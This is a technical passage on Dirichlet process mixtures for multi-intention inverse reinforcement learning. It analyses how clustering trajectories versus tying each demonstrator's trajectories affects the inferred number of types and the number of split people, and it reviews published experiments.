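An analyst with a working trajectory-level sampler might keep its prior and simply forbid any partition that splits a person. The partitions that remain are the same as under tying, but their probabilities are not. Up to a constant, the two priors are

Constrained: α^K ∏ₖ (Mₖ − 1)!

Tied: α^K ∏ₖ (mₖ − 1)!

where Mₖ is the number of trajectories in type k and mₖ is the number of people.

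If two people have ten trajectories each and α = 1, merging them makes one cluster of twenty trajectories, which has weight 19! under the constrained prior. Keeping them apart makes two clusters of ten, with weight 9! · 9!. The constrained prior favours merging by 19!/(9! · 9!), or 923,780 to 1. Under the prior over people, the weights are 1! for merging and 0! · 0! for keeping them apart, so the odds are even.

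The size of this number comes from how many partitions the constraint rules out. Without the constraint, the prior probability of a single cluster of twenty trajectories is 1/20 and that of two clusters of ten is 1/200, so the odds are only ten to one. But there are 92,378 ways to divide twenty trajectories into two groups of ten, and only one of them separates the two people's trajectories. The constraint removes the other 92,377, and with them nearly all of the prior probability of two equal clusters.

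Real data may not overcome such odds. Suppose two drivers each make 100 toll-road choices, ten on each of ten trajectories, and one takes the toll road 70 times and the other 30 times. If G₀ makes every toll-road probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, these data favour two types over one by about two million to one. Tying at α = 1 leaves those odds unchanged, while the constrained prior reduces them to 2.2 to 1. With 20 people and ten trajectories each, the constrained prior favours a single type for everyone over all alternatives combined by about 10^16 to 1.

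Raising α does not fix the problem. Setting it to 923,780 would restore even odds for two people, but with a third person of the same kind, the constrained prior would favour one type for all three over three separate types by 217 to 1. The prior over people gives odds of 2 to 1 for the same comparison at α = 1.

Shental, Bar-Hillel and colleagues (2003), in *Computing Gaussian Mixture Models with EM using Equivalence Constraints*, describe the same choice for mixtures with a fixed number of clusters, where groups of data points are known to share a source. If each group draws its source once, the cluster's share enters the formula once per group. If the points arise independently and somebody links them afterwards, the share enters once per point and the formula needs a normalising term. They consider the first assumption appropriate when the links come from continuity in time, as with a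 face in successive video frames, and the second when uncoordinated teachers each group a sample of the data. A study that recruits Ines and then records four of her shifts matches the first assumption, provided her reward is stable. The second would be right if someone had collected anonymous shifts and an expert had later declared that certain shifts shared a reward.

*Unsupervised and Constrained Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Verb Clustering* (Vlachos, Korhonen and Ghahramani, 2009) puts such constraints into a Dirichlet process mixture. Linked customers arrive at the restaurant together and sit down one after another at the same table. Each adds to the table's weight for the next, so ten linked customers who join a table of ten contribute 10 × 11 × … × 19, compared with α × 9! for opening a new table. At α = 1 the ratio is again 923,780. The scheme is reasonable for verb clustering,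 where the units are 204 verbs and the links are extra information about pairs of verbs. Adding 50 links improved the scores by 7 to 8 per cent and reduced the average number of clusters by roughly four, from about 38. Reusing the scheme with people as the linked groups would give the constrained prior, and the distortion would grow quickly with n.

### Choosing α for the unit

With α = 1, the expected number of types among 20 people is 3.6. To expect the same number among their 200 trajectories, an analyst has to lower α to about 0.49. With α = 5 at both levels, the expected number would rise from 8.5 for people to 19.1 for trajectories. But the right number to expect may differ between levels, since a population with two kinds of driver could well produce four kinds of shift.

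Lee recommends specifying how many clusters to expect among the study's units and how uncertain that number is, then fitting a gamma distribution for α to match both. The match holds only for that number of units. For example, under the common default, a gamma distribution with shape and rate both 1, the expected number of clusters rises from about 4 for 50 units to about 8 for 2,000.

A prior can also imply a plausible number of components but implausible component sizes. In one of Lee's examples, the prior for 50 units implies about five components on average, yet a randomly chosen unit has a 49 per cent chance of belonging to a component that holds more than half the population. That prior is unsuitable for an analyst who expects five types of similar size.

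Vicentini and Jermyn (2025), in *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, prefer to set the prior through the relationship between the largest shares, which doesn't depend on the sample size. This suits a taxi firm that keeps hiring drivers and wants to keep the same prior. The firm would still need to reconsider the prior if it switched between clustering episodes and clustering drivers, because beliefs about shares of episodes are different from beliefs about shares of people.

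The program can also learn α from the data. Neal notes that, given the partition, α depends only on the number of clusters. Its conditional density is proportional to its prior density times α^K / [α(α + 1)…(α + m − 1)], where m must be the number of units that received labels. With four types in use, this fraction peaks at α ≈ 1.2 for 20 people but at about 0.58 for 200 trajectories, so a tied sampler that still uses m = Nn here will keep α too low. In Lee's simulations and applications, changing the prior could considerably change the inferred number of clusters but hardly affected the estimates for individual units. A reported K should therefore come with its values under other reasonable priors.

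### How the samplers behave

Moving a demonstrator to another type is a larger step than moving one trajectory. If each of ten trajectories is three times as probable under the current type as under the proposed one, the trajectory-level sampler accepts a given move one time in three, while the tied sampler accepts the joint move one time in 59,049. This is usually appropriate, because ten trajectories are better evidence than one, but it also makes new types harder to open. For example, a driver might take the toll road at three of the ten junctions in each shift and belong to a type that fits exactly. If the sampler draws a new type's toll-road probability uniformly between 0 and 1, it accepts the new type 34 per cent of the time when the driver has one shift and 11 per cent of the time when the driver has ten. Going from one shift to ten reduces the acceptance rate by a factor of about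 √10 for each well-determined reward weight, so with six such weights it falls roughly a thousandfold.

The trajectory-level sampler has the opposite problem. To move a person's ten trajectories to a new type, it must move them one by one, through states in which the person is split. Neal describes a similar obstacle in samplers that update one observation's parameters at a time, where observations that belong together can change their shared parameters only by passing through improbable states. So it isn't clear in advance which sampler will explore better. Spare rewards, as in Algorithm 8, help at both levels, as do split-merge moves, which propose dividing or joining whole clusters. A tied sampler can also draw new weights near the person's own best fit instead of from G₀, if the acceptance ratio corrects for it. It is sensible to start some runs with everyone in one type and others with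 one type per person. If the runs settle on different values of K, the analyst shouldn't trust any of them.

A sampler that explores slowly can make results look robust to the choice of α. Katupilla and Lakshminath ran their sampler on 20 trajectories for 300 sweeps and found three types at α = 1, 3 and 5, with identical agreement scores, even though the expected number of types under the prior rises from 3.6 to 8.5 over that range. They suspect that the chain was stuck, since 500 sweeps at α = 5 recovered the two true types perfectly. Their parallel version can also overcount types. It split the trajectories between processors, then matched types whose weights were almost identical. With 16 processors it reported 16 to 18 types, because small random differences made copies of the same type look distinct.

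Tying stops people with many trajectories from dominating the shares, but they still dominate the rewards. In Shental and colleagues' update formulas for the first assumption, each linked group counts once towards a cluster's share, but its weight in the cluster's mean is proportional to its size. The reward step of the tied sampler works the same way. If a type has three drivers, with 40, 4 and 4 shifts, the first supplies 83 per cent of the evidence about the reward that all three are assumed to share. Using the same number of shifts from each driver would even this out, but would discard data.

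If all of a demonstrator's trajectories must belong to the same cluster, the number of clusters K cannot exceed the number of demonstrators N. Three taxi drivers, for example, can yield at most three types, however varied their shifts. Clustering trajectories individually allows up to Nn clusters, where n is the number of trajectories per demonstrator. If K exceeds N, at least one demonstrator's trajectories must be split between clusters.

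## Why one person's trajectories end up in several types

Even when K is right, trajectory-level clustering can assign one person's trajectories to more than one type. If Ravi's shifts land in two types, there are three possible reasons. Both types may be real, with Ravi belonging to only one and a shift or two assigned to the other by chance. One of the types may be spurious. Or Ravi may have wanted different things on different days, in which case the split is correct. Ravi gets more than one label in all three cases, but the right response differs. For example, longer trajectories reduce chance misassignments, whereas more trajectories of the same length can add spurious types.

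### Strays between types that exist

Suppose a population contains two equally common types and the analyst knows both exactly. At every decision, type 1 goes left with probability 0.7 and type 2 with probability 0.3. Each trajectory consists of five independent decisions (H = 5), so the more probable label is type 1 after three or more lefts and type 2 otherwise. A type 1 person goes left at most twice with probability

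0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.163

and the same figure holds for type 2 with left and right exchanged. About 16 per cent of trajectories therefore get the wrong label. A person with ten trajectories escapes a split only if all ten labels are right, which has probability 0.837¹⁰ ≈ 0.17, or if all ten are wrong, which practically never happens. So about 83 per cent of people end up split, although nobody changed and the analyst had the right rewards and the right number of types.

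With two trajectories per person the split rate would be 27 per cent, and with four it would be 51 per cent, so a split rate is hard to interpret without n and H. The split rate also depends on how the analyst chooses labels from the model's output. A trajectory with three lefts and two rights has a 70 per cent probability of being type 1, so a Markov chain sampler will put it in type 2 in 30 per cent of its sweeps. On average, a single sweep mislabels 24 per cent of trajectories and splits 94 per cent of people. An analyst who uses the labels from the last sweep will therefore report more split people than one who gives each trajectory its most probable label, even with the same model and data.

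Usually only a minority of a person's trajectories end up in the wrong type. In this example, 98.6 per cent of people have at least six of their ten trajectories in the right type, so a majority vote over the labels would classify nearly everyone correctly. Tying each person's trajectories to a single type is more accurate because it scores all fifty decisions together. It puts only about one person in 600 in the wrong type.

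### Types that match no reward

A Dirichlet process mixture has to infer the types as well as the labels, and it tends to add small types. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, proved this for a very simple case. All the data come from one normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown means, with α = 1. The correct number of clusters is one, but the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0 as the data accumulate.

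The prior on cluster sizes is mostly responsible. With m units and α = 1, a single cluster has prior probability 1/m. Each partition that separates one unit from the rest has probability 1/[m(m − 1)], but there are m such partitions, so together they have probability 1/(m − 1). The prior therefore makes a split into one large cluster and one single-member cluster slightly more probable than no split. For two clusters of sizes a and m − a, the total probability is 1/[a(m − a)], which is largest when one cluster has only one member. If 200 trajectories form two types under this prior, there is a 39 per cent chance that the smaller type has five members or fewer. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*, identify this preference for unequal sizes as the main cause, rather than the growth in the expected number of clusters.

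The data do little to prevent stray clusters. In the normal example, giving one data point its own cluster lowers the likelihood by a factor of about √2 at most, even if the point sits in the middle of the group. Any of the m points could be the stray, so single-point clusters alone are enough to keep the posterior probability of one cluster from settling above 74 per cent. Miller and Harrison then add the contributions from stray clusters of two points, three points and so on, and the sum grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

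The more general theorem in Miller and Harrison's longer paper also covers discrete data, provided that some outcome is possible under every parameter value and the base distribution is continuous. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so trajectories of fixed length in a finite decision process appear to qualify. The conclusion is weaker than in the normal example. With α fixed, the theorem shows only that the posterior probability of the true number of types does not converge to 1.

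Neither result gives the size of the excess. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, gives it for components that differ only in their location, assuming the component model is correct. If α is fixed and large enough, the number of clusters in the posterior grows in proportion to α log m, as it does under the prior. However, the share of the data outside the true components shrinks almost as fast as 1/√m. The large clusters are therefore correct even though the number of clusters is wrong, and Ascolani considers that number a peculiar summary of a clustering.

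That defence is weaker for an analyst who counts the people whose trajectories fall into several types. If the share of misassigned trajectories shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the total number of trajectories, their number can still grow like √m. For 20 people with 100 trajectories each, √2000 is about 45, or more than two misassigned trajectories per person. This figure is only an order of magnitude, because the bound has unknown constants and softmax policies are not a location family. Still, a clustering can assign 98 per cent of trajectories correctly and split most people across types.

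Recording more episodes of the same people can therefore add types to the posterior as well as to the prior. At α = 1, going from 10 to 100 trajectories per person would raise the prior expected number of types by roughly two if each trajectory is clustered separately. Tying all of a person's trajectories to one type keeps the number of clustered units the same.

### Learning α, and getting the component model wrong

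Miller and Harrison hold α fixed, so an extra cluster changes the prior weight by the same factor α however much data there is. Most practical programs instead put a prior on α. A large data set in few clusters is then evidence that α is small, and the plausible values of α shrink like 1/log m, which makes extra clusters steadily less probable. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) show in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that, in the cases they analyse, this is enough for the posterior to settle on the true number of clusters.

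Those cases differ considerably from inverse reinforcement learning. The main theorem requires components with bounded support, far enough apart that no observation could have come from two of them. Softmax policies can't satisfy this, because any sequence of actions has some probability under every reward. The prior on α must also make large values rare enough. In one worked example, the proof requires a gamma prior to have a rate of at least 38, which with a shape of 1 means an average α of at most about 0.026. The common default is a rate of 1. The theorem doesn't show that this default works, but it could, because the conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary.

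The component model must also be exactly right. Ascolani and colleagues expect even a small error in it to make the number of clusters diverge, because the mixture needs more and more components to approximate a shape that no single component has. An IRL model can be wrong in many ways. The analyst may use one η for people who differ in carefulness, leave out a feature that people care about, or get the transition probabilities slightly wrong.

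In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) examined how much this matters at ordinary sample sizes. They simulated two-dimensional points from four normal clusters, in 50 data sets of 500 points and 50 of 10,000, and used the common default prior on α, an exponential with rate 1. With the correct component model, the Dirichlet process mixture still tended to overcount the clusters at 10,000 points, but only modestly. They then summarized the sampled clusterings with a single clustering, chosen to have the smallest average distance from the samples, as measured by variation of information. This summary had four clusters in all 50 of the larger data sets.

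Chaumeny and colleagues next fitted a model that assumes the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each cluster, which is false for one of the four clusters. The same summary then usually gave seven clusters. In the clustering they display, four components together approximate the single tilted cluster that the model cannot represent. Summarising removed the tiny stray clusters but not these extra components. I expect that in IRL, too, sensible summaries can correct for the Dirichlet process's own tendency to overcount, but will probably not remove a type that exists because the reward model is wrong.

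Some summaries are also unreasonable. On one of the data sets with 10,000 points, a method based on the adjusted Rand index, a common measure of agreement between clusterings, returned 161 clusters, while one based on variation of information returned four.

The analyst can instead merge small or nearly identical clusters after sampling. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) proves that one such procedure recovers the true number for several kinds of mixture, as long as the component model is correct. The procedure needs a threshold that depends on how fast the estimates converge, and Chaumeny and colleagues note that this rate is available for Gaussian mixtures. With softmax trajectories, the analyst would have to choose the threshold by judgement. Deleting types merely because they are small is risky, since one of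 the four true clusters in the simulations held only 1 per cent of the data, and the type of a driver who drives differently from the other 99 in a hundred would also be small.

Miller and Harrison object that pruning tiny clusters abandons the Dirichlet process model without replacing it with a definite model. They prefer a prior directly on the number of components. Alamichel and colleagues list that approach as consistent when the component model is correct, but report that the number of components it infers diverges when the component model is wrong. Changing the prior on partitions therefore does not correct for a poor reward model.

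A reward model can also be deliberately simple. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the observations into groups so that a simple reward explains each group, instead of searching for one complex reward that explains everything. This can describe and predict behaviour well. But a driver with one complicated reward may then receive several simple types, and it would be a mistake to count them as separate motives.

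### People who do pursue different rewards

Some splits are genuine, as when a driver is careful one day and hurried the next, and removing them would make the result worse.

The labels alone are often not enough to identify someone who switches types. In the population with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, suppose someone follows type 1 in eight trajectories and type 2 in the other two. On average, three of their ten labels will be type 2. Someone who always follows type 1 averages 1.6, but 21 per cent of these people have three or more. The overall split rate is even less informative, since it would rise only from 83 to 85 per cent if a tenth of the population switched in this way.

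### Blended types under tying

Tying all of Lena's trajectories to one type could blend her two opposite shifts into a type that fits neither. A population of people like her can produce many such blended types.

Suppose every driver has the same two motives, and takes the toll road at nine junctions in ten when following one and at one in ten when following the other, but drivers differ in how often they follow each. Over ten shifts of ten junctions, a driver who follows the toll-road motive on three shifts makes about 34 toll-road choices out of 100, and one who follows it on seven shifts makes about 66. If G₀ makes all toll-road probabilities equally likely and α = 1, the odds under the tied model are about 5,300 to 1 that these two drivers belong to different types. One type takes the toll road about a third of the time and the other about two thirds, although the rate on each actual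 shift was about nine in ten or one in ten.

A third driver, who follows each motive on five shifts, makes about 50 toll-road choices. With 100 choices each, the evidence for separating this driver from the one who makes 34 is weak, about 2.4 to 1. With ten times as many shifts in the same proportions, it rises to about 10¹⁰ to 1. K is then the number of different proportions that the record is long enough to tell apart, not the number of motives. If every driver has a different proportion, K can approach N.

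Trajectory-level clustering handles this population better if the shifts are long enough to identify. Another option is a mixed-membership model, which *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (Zhou, Gu and Dunson, 2025) mentions as an extension of latent-class models. Each person has their own weights over the types instead of a single label, so two drivers can share both motives and differ only in how often they act on each.

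### How long records break up a group

Tying all of a person's trajectories to one type can also produce too many types, even when each person's reward never changes. No two people have exactly the same reward, and a long enough record will reveal small differences between people whom the analyst would prefer to group together.

Consider a person in a type with 19 other members. Let δ be the average amount by which the person's own best reward weights raise the log-likelihood of one trajectory, compared with the group's weights. Over n trajectories, leaving the group raises the log-likelihood by nδ. Two things count against leaving:

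- The Chinese restaurant process gives odds of 19 to α in favour of the existing type, which costs log(19/α).
- The likelihood of a new type is an average over all the weights that G₀ allows. As the record grows, the range of weights that fit well narrows like 1/√n in each of the D dimensions of the reward, so the average falls like n^(−D/2) relative to the best fit. This costs about (D/2) log n.

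The second cost appears explicitly in the normal example from Miller and Harrison, where D = 1 and the likelihood of a cluster of n points contains the factor 1/√(n + 1). The person leaves the group roughly when

nδ > (D/2) log n + log(cluster size/α)

with natural logarithms throughout. This is an approximation. It treats the group's weights as known and drops constants that depend on G₀ and on how informative each trajectory is, so the exact crossing point should not be taken seriously.

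For δ = 0.2, D = 5 and α = 1, it gives:

| Trajectories, n | Gain, nδ | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.7 | Stays in the group |
| 50 | 10 | 12.7 | Stays in the group |
| 70 | 14 | 13.6 | Leaves, narrowly |
| 100 | 20 | 14.5 | Leaves |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20.2 | Leaves |

A δ of 0.2 is a small difference. If a group takes the toll road 90 per cent of the time, a driver who takes it 83.5 per cent of the time has a δ of about 0.2 per ten-junction shift. An analyst with ten shifts per driver would report one type, but with a hundred would put this driver in a separate type. If the other members differ from the group by similar amounts, they will leave too, and each departure shrinks the group and makes it slightly easier to leave.

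Lowering α hardly helps, because the gain grows in proportion to n while α enters only through a logarithm. Keeping this person in the group would require an α below about 0.004 at n = 100 and below 5 × 10⁻¹¹ at n = 200.

Whether these extra types are spurious depends partly on how "spurious" is defined. The people do differ, so each type matches somebody's reward. But a taxi firm that wanted to identify broad kinds of driver would learn only that its drivers differ from one another.

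Trajectory-level clustering is much less prone to this failure. Suppose 20 people have 100 trajectories each and all share one type. Giving one person's trajectories their own type lowers the log prior by about 398 under the trajectory-level prior, compared with 2.9 under the tied prior. A gain of 20 is far too small to offset a drop of 398, so the difference between that person and the rest stays hidden, which may or may not be what the analyst wants.

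### What theory says about long records

Statisticians have studied a similar limit, in which the number of units stays fixed while the data on each unit grow. Chandra, Canale and Dunson (2020), in *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering*, give conditions under which the posterior puts either every unit in its own cluster or all of them in one. The outcome depends on the component model and the prior on its parameters. With normal clusters, each unit gets its own cluster if the clusters share a covariance matrix, and all the units end up together if each cluster has its own. Neither the true grouping nor the prior on partitions affects the outcome, provided that every partition has some prior probability.

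Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this result for yes-or-no data. In their setting, every unit comes from the same cluster, all answers are fair coin flips, and the component model is correct. As the number of questions grows, the posterior still puts each unit in its own cluster.

This does not carry over directly to tying, because in both papers the number of parameters grows with the record. Each new question adds an unknown probability for every cluster, whereas a reward has D weights however many trajectories a person supplies. If two people share exactly the same reward, δ is 0 and the penalty for separating them keeps growing with log n, so longer records should bring them together. A group in a tied IRL model breaks up only if the people in it really differ, or if an error in the model looks like such a difference.

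Dependence between a person's trajectories is a likely source of such errors. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (Iwashige, Wakayama and colleagues, 2025) studies the clustering of curves, each measured at many points. Most models treat the measurement errors at neighbouring points as independent, but these errors tend to be correlated. For a fixed number of curves, and under conditions on how smooth the curves and errors are, the ratio between such a model's probability of opening a new cluster and the correct model's grows without bound as the number of points increases. The model treats a random drift that affects many points as many separate pieces of evidence that the curve is different.

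Tied trajectories have the same weakness, so a habit such as avoiding one junction can give Ines a spurious type of her own. Iwashige and colleagues find that an ordinary Dirichlet process performs well once the model includes the dependence. They argue that the independence assumption can contribute more to overclustering than the prior on partitions does.

As a different remedy, Chandra and colleagues suggest clustering a small number of hidden variables for each unit instead of the raw data. In an IRL version, each driver would have their own reward weights, and a type would cover a range of similar weights instead of a single set. Observing more shifts would then give a more precise estimate of a driver's weights within that range, but the evidence for removing the driver from the type would not keep growing. This makes the model larger, and the analyst has to choose how much the weights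 can vary within one type or estimate it from the data.

### How trajectory-level clustering can find too few types

Clustering trajectories can also produce too few types when the trajectories are short. If the two equally common types, which go left with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, make only one decision per trajectory, half the trajectories go left overall, exactly as they would with a single type that goes left half the time. Clustering the trajectories separately cannot distinguish these explanations, however many trajectories there are. The tied model can distinguish them if each person supplies many trajectories, because some people mostly go left and others mostly go right.

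With five decisions per trajectory, the two explanations differ, because two types produce more trajectories of all lefts or all rights than a single type would. But each trajectory raises the log-likelihood of two types relative to one by only about 0.10 on average, so 20 trajectories add about 2 and 200 add about 20. In a small data set, this gain may not outweigh the penalty for an extra type, in which case the analyst will see one type that goes left half the time. Overlap can also cause trouble with longer trajectories. Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler repeatedly merged two of their three true types because the trajectories were too similar.

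Clustering trajectories can therefore produce more or fewer types than clustering demonstrators, depending on the population. For twenty consistent people with short trajectories, clustering trajectories may produce one type and clustering demonstrators two. If the twenty people instead mix two motives in different proportions, and their trajectories are long enough to identify each motive, clustering trajectories may produce two types and clustering demonstrators nearly twenty.

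## What experiments report about type counts and split people

The most informative published experiment on split people used the video game Mario Bros. Choi and Kim collected three trajectories from each of four players. The expert collects coins and kills enemies, the coin collector avoids killing, the enemy killer avoids coins, and a player nicknamed Speedy Gonzales avoids both. Choi and Kim clustered the twelve trajectories without using the players' names, using their own Dirichlet process mixture and the expectation-maximization method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. They ran the latter once with at most four types and once with at most eight.

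| Method | Expert | Coin collector | Enemy killer | Speedy Gonzales | Types used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process mixture | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| At most four types | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| At most eight types | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

The Dirichlet process mixture found five types for four players and split two of them between types. Choi and Kim count only one error, the coin collector's first trajectory, which the method put in the expert's type. They don't count type 4 as an error, presumably because it doesn't mix players. This is a fair way to score whether the method confuses one player with another, but an analyst who wants to know how many kinds of player there are would count type 4 as a second error.

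All three runs split the same two players, and each keeps together 8 of the 12 pairs of trajectories that share a player. The Dirichlet process mixture still does much better overall because it puts only 3 pairs from different players into the same type, compared with 13 for each of the other runs.

The coin collector's stray trajectory could easily be due to chance. When Choi and Kim simulated the learned rewards on 20 random levels, the expert's type killed 3.1 enemies per level and the coin collector's type killed 1.6, while both collected about 21.6 coins. If kills followed a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of chance events, 22 per cent of the coin collector's runs would have three or more kills and so look more like the expert's. The chance of at least one such run in three is about one half. This calculation considers only kills, but it suggests that a player with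 a constant reward could well produce the pattern 1, 2, 2.

The enemy killer's split is harder to explain. All three runs separate the third trajectory from the other two, so it probably did look different, although the runs use the same data and so don't confirm each other independently. Types 3 and 4 both give killing a weight of 1.00 and coins a negative weight, −1.00 and −0.42. In simulation they collected similar numbers of coins, 7.55 and 7.85 per level, but type 3 killed 2.8 enemies and type 4 killed 1.9. Choi and Kim print the weights for only two of the eight features, so the types may differ more in the other six. Type 4 rests on a single trajectory, so it could be spurious, or the enemy killer may have played differently that time.

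At α = 1, the trajectory-level prior alone would split a player with three trajectories with probability 2/3, so two split players out of four is not many.

Requiring all of a player's trajectories to share one type would have allowed at most four types. The published labels do not show which types those would have been; for example, the coin collector might have kept a separate type or joined the expert. Working this out would require the likelihood of each trajectory under each candidate reward, which Choi and Kim do not report.

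### Simulated drivers and grid worlds

On the simulated highway, with three artificial drivers and three trajectories each, Choi and Kim's mixture found an average of 3.3 types (standard error 0.15) over ten data sets with a uniform prior on the reward weights, and 3.1 (standard error 0.10) with a normal prior. If each data set yielded a whole number of types, then with the uniform prior three data sets must have had four types and seven must have had three. With the normal prior, one must have had four types and nine must have had three.

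Each data set with four types must contain a split driver, so the method split at least 3 of the 30 drivers with the uniform prior and at least 1 with the normal prior. The true numbers can't be much higher, because the clusterings almost perfectly matched the drivers' identities, with F-scores of 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1.

Overcounts and undercounts can cancel out in such averages. The method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, when allowed up to six types, also averaged 3.1, but its larger standard error of 0.18 implies that it found four types in two data sets and only two in another. When allowed up to three types, it averaged 2.2.

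The highway is an easier test than Mario Bros. because the artificial drivers follow fixed rewards and the algorithm is given the transition rule, which describes how each action changes the situation on the road. For Mario Bros., Choi and Kim had only a simulator, so they had to learn the rewards with a different method, relative entropy IRL, which does not need the transition rule.

The highway results also provide little evidence about how well tying would work. Each driver has a different reward, so the correct demonstrator-level clustering puts every driver in a separate type. A tied model could err only by merging drivers. To test whether it groups people correctly, an experiment needs several people who share a reward.

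Choi and Kim's grid world has the same limitation. It has three agents with three randomly generated rewards, and each agent supplies between 2 and 12 trajectories of 40 steps. They plot the number of clusters but do not list the values. They also plot two measures of agreement with the true grouping, and their method scored better on both than the alternative did with three, six or nine types allowed. Neither measure shows whether the remaining errors are split agents or merged ones. As the data grow from 6 to 36 trajectories, the expected number of types under the prior rises from 2.5 to 4.2 at α = 1, so a count near three is only modest evidence that the data, and not the prior, determined it.

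### Types that are copies of each other

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their method on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles. One expert avoided the puddles on the way to the goal and supplied five trajectories, while the other ignored the puddles and supplied seven. The researchers asked for five clusters "to allow some flexibility." When they inspected the five resulting clusters, they found only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies.

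Maximum likelihood gives the method no reason to remove copies. If two types have the same reward weights w, their contribution to the probability of a trajectory is

ρ₁P(τ | w) + ρ₂P(τ | w) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂)P(τ | w)

which is exactly what one type with their combined share would contribute. An analyst who took the five clusters at face value would therefore overcount the types, and could overcount split people too. If two of one expert's trajectories fell into different copies, that expert would appear to have two rewards. Comparing the policies that the types produce, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did, avoids this. Comparing the weights is less reliable, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.

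Some trajectories were also ambiguous. After one iteration, the method gave a route by the expert who ignores puddles a 0.3 probability of belonging to the other expert. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues consider it correct to divide such a trajectory between clusters, and it is correct for predicting behaviour. But if the analyst converts the probabilities to single labels, the routes of a person who ignores puddles can end up in different clusters because one of them happened to miss the puddles.

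In the same researchers' car simulator experiment, one person drove in four styles, and the researchers set the number of clusters to six. They report how well the resulting policies drove, but not how many of the six clusters were distinct.

### When the count depends on the run

Given ten red-seeking and ten blue-seeking trajectories, Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler recovered both true types after 500 sweeps, but found three types after 300 sweeps when α was between 1 and 5. With α at 7 or 10, it found four types.

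The 300-sweep result had errors beyond one surplus type. It scored 0.458 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the score expected by chance. Splitting one true type in two, without mixing red and blue, would have scored at least 0.73, so the sampler must also have grouped some red-seeking trajectories with blue-seeking ones. The run at α = 7 found four types, a less accurate count, but its clustering was more accurate, with a score of 0.667.

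Katupilla and Lakshminath also write that their main run settled on two types by about sweep 250, although a run with the same settings still had three types at sweep 300. The two runs may have started from different random seeds. If so, the number of sweeps needed varies considerably from run to run, and one successful run is weak evidence that 500 sweeps are enough.

Even the successful run did not clearly recover the rewards. Katupilla and Lakshminath scale the weights to unit length and measure the distance from each true reward to the nearest recovered one. The average was 1.355, which corresponds to nearly a right angle (about 85 degrees) between the true and recovered weights. They nevertheless say the relevant weights were recovered accurately. One possible reason for the large distance is that the default grid contains no blue objects, so behaviour there reveals nothing about how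 much an agent likes blue. With three types after 300 sweeps, the distance was smaller, 1.054. This measure can favour surplus types, because each extra type is another candidate for the nearest match.

Their account of a harder test, with three true types and 30 trajectories, is inconsistent. They state that the sampler found three types "in all runs", but they also say that on a second grid it found three only between sweeps 150 and 250 and then repeatedly merged two of them. The agreement scores were 0.58 on the first grid and 0.48 on the second. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the method can reliably count three types.

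The parallel version of the sampler did not detect copies of the same type. With 16 processors, it reported 16 to 18 types, roughly one per processor. Agreement with the true grouping fell from 0.800 on one processor to 0.035 on 16, but the error in the reward weights hardly changed, so checking only the rewards would not have revealed the problem.

None of these counts shows how many people were split, because Katupilla and Lakshminath's trajectories are not labeled by demonstrator. If one person had produced all the red-seeking trajectories and another all the blue-seeking ones, three types would mean that at least one of these people was split.

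In other experiments, α does affect the count. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) replaced the linear reward with a neural network but kept the Chinese restaurant process over trajectories. With three true rewards and 16 trajectories for each, its two algorithms inferred more types as α increased. The learned policies performed best when α was between 0.5 and 1. For 48 trajectories, those values give a prior mean of 2.9 to 4.5 types, so the method worked best when the prior mean was already close to the true number. An analyst with real data would not know which values of α achieve this.

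Bighashdel and colleagues also varied the true number of rewards from one to six and compared their methods with versions fixed at two or five types. The fixed versions did worse when their number was wrong, while the versions that inferred the number were less sensitive to the change. This supports inferring K but does not show that the inferred K was exact, because they measured the value lost by following the learned policy, and an extra type whose reward is nearly right adds little to that loss.

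A high likelihood does not guarantee an accurate clustering either. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, ran expectation-maximization on simulated grids with three intentions and 100 trajectories. They compared random starting points with ones obtained by first clustering the trajectories on their features. The final likelihoods were statistically indistinguishable, but the clusterings from random starts were further from the truth, at 0.13 against 0.03 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. One person's trajectories could therefore be split between clusters in one solution and kept together in another that fits the data about equally well.

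### Taxi trips without taxi drivers

Snoswell and colleagues also applied their method to GPS records of taxi trips in Porto, where nobody knows the true number of types. They first fitted a nonparametric mixture of normal distributions to the trips' features, which suggested about three clusters, and then learned three rewards. The features include the distance driven on each kind of road and in each part of the city, so some clusters may reflect where passengers were going rather than what drivers preferred.

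Snoswell and colleagues report that 85 to 90 per cent of "taxi drivers" share a preference for roads with higher speed limits, but this percentage is a share of trips, because their model labels each trip separately and does not use drivers' identities. It could mean that nearly nine drivers in ten always prefer fast roads, or that every driver prefers them on nearly nine trips in ten. The second possibility is plausible because, as they point out, a driver may change route when a passenger asks to save time or money. Clustering the trips by driver, or tabulating each driver's labels, would help to distinguish the two cases.

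### Experiments that label people

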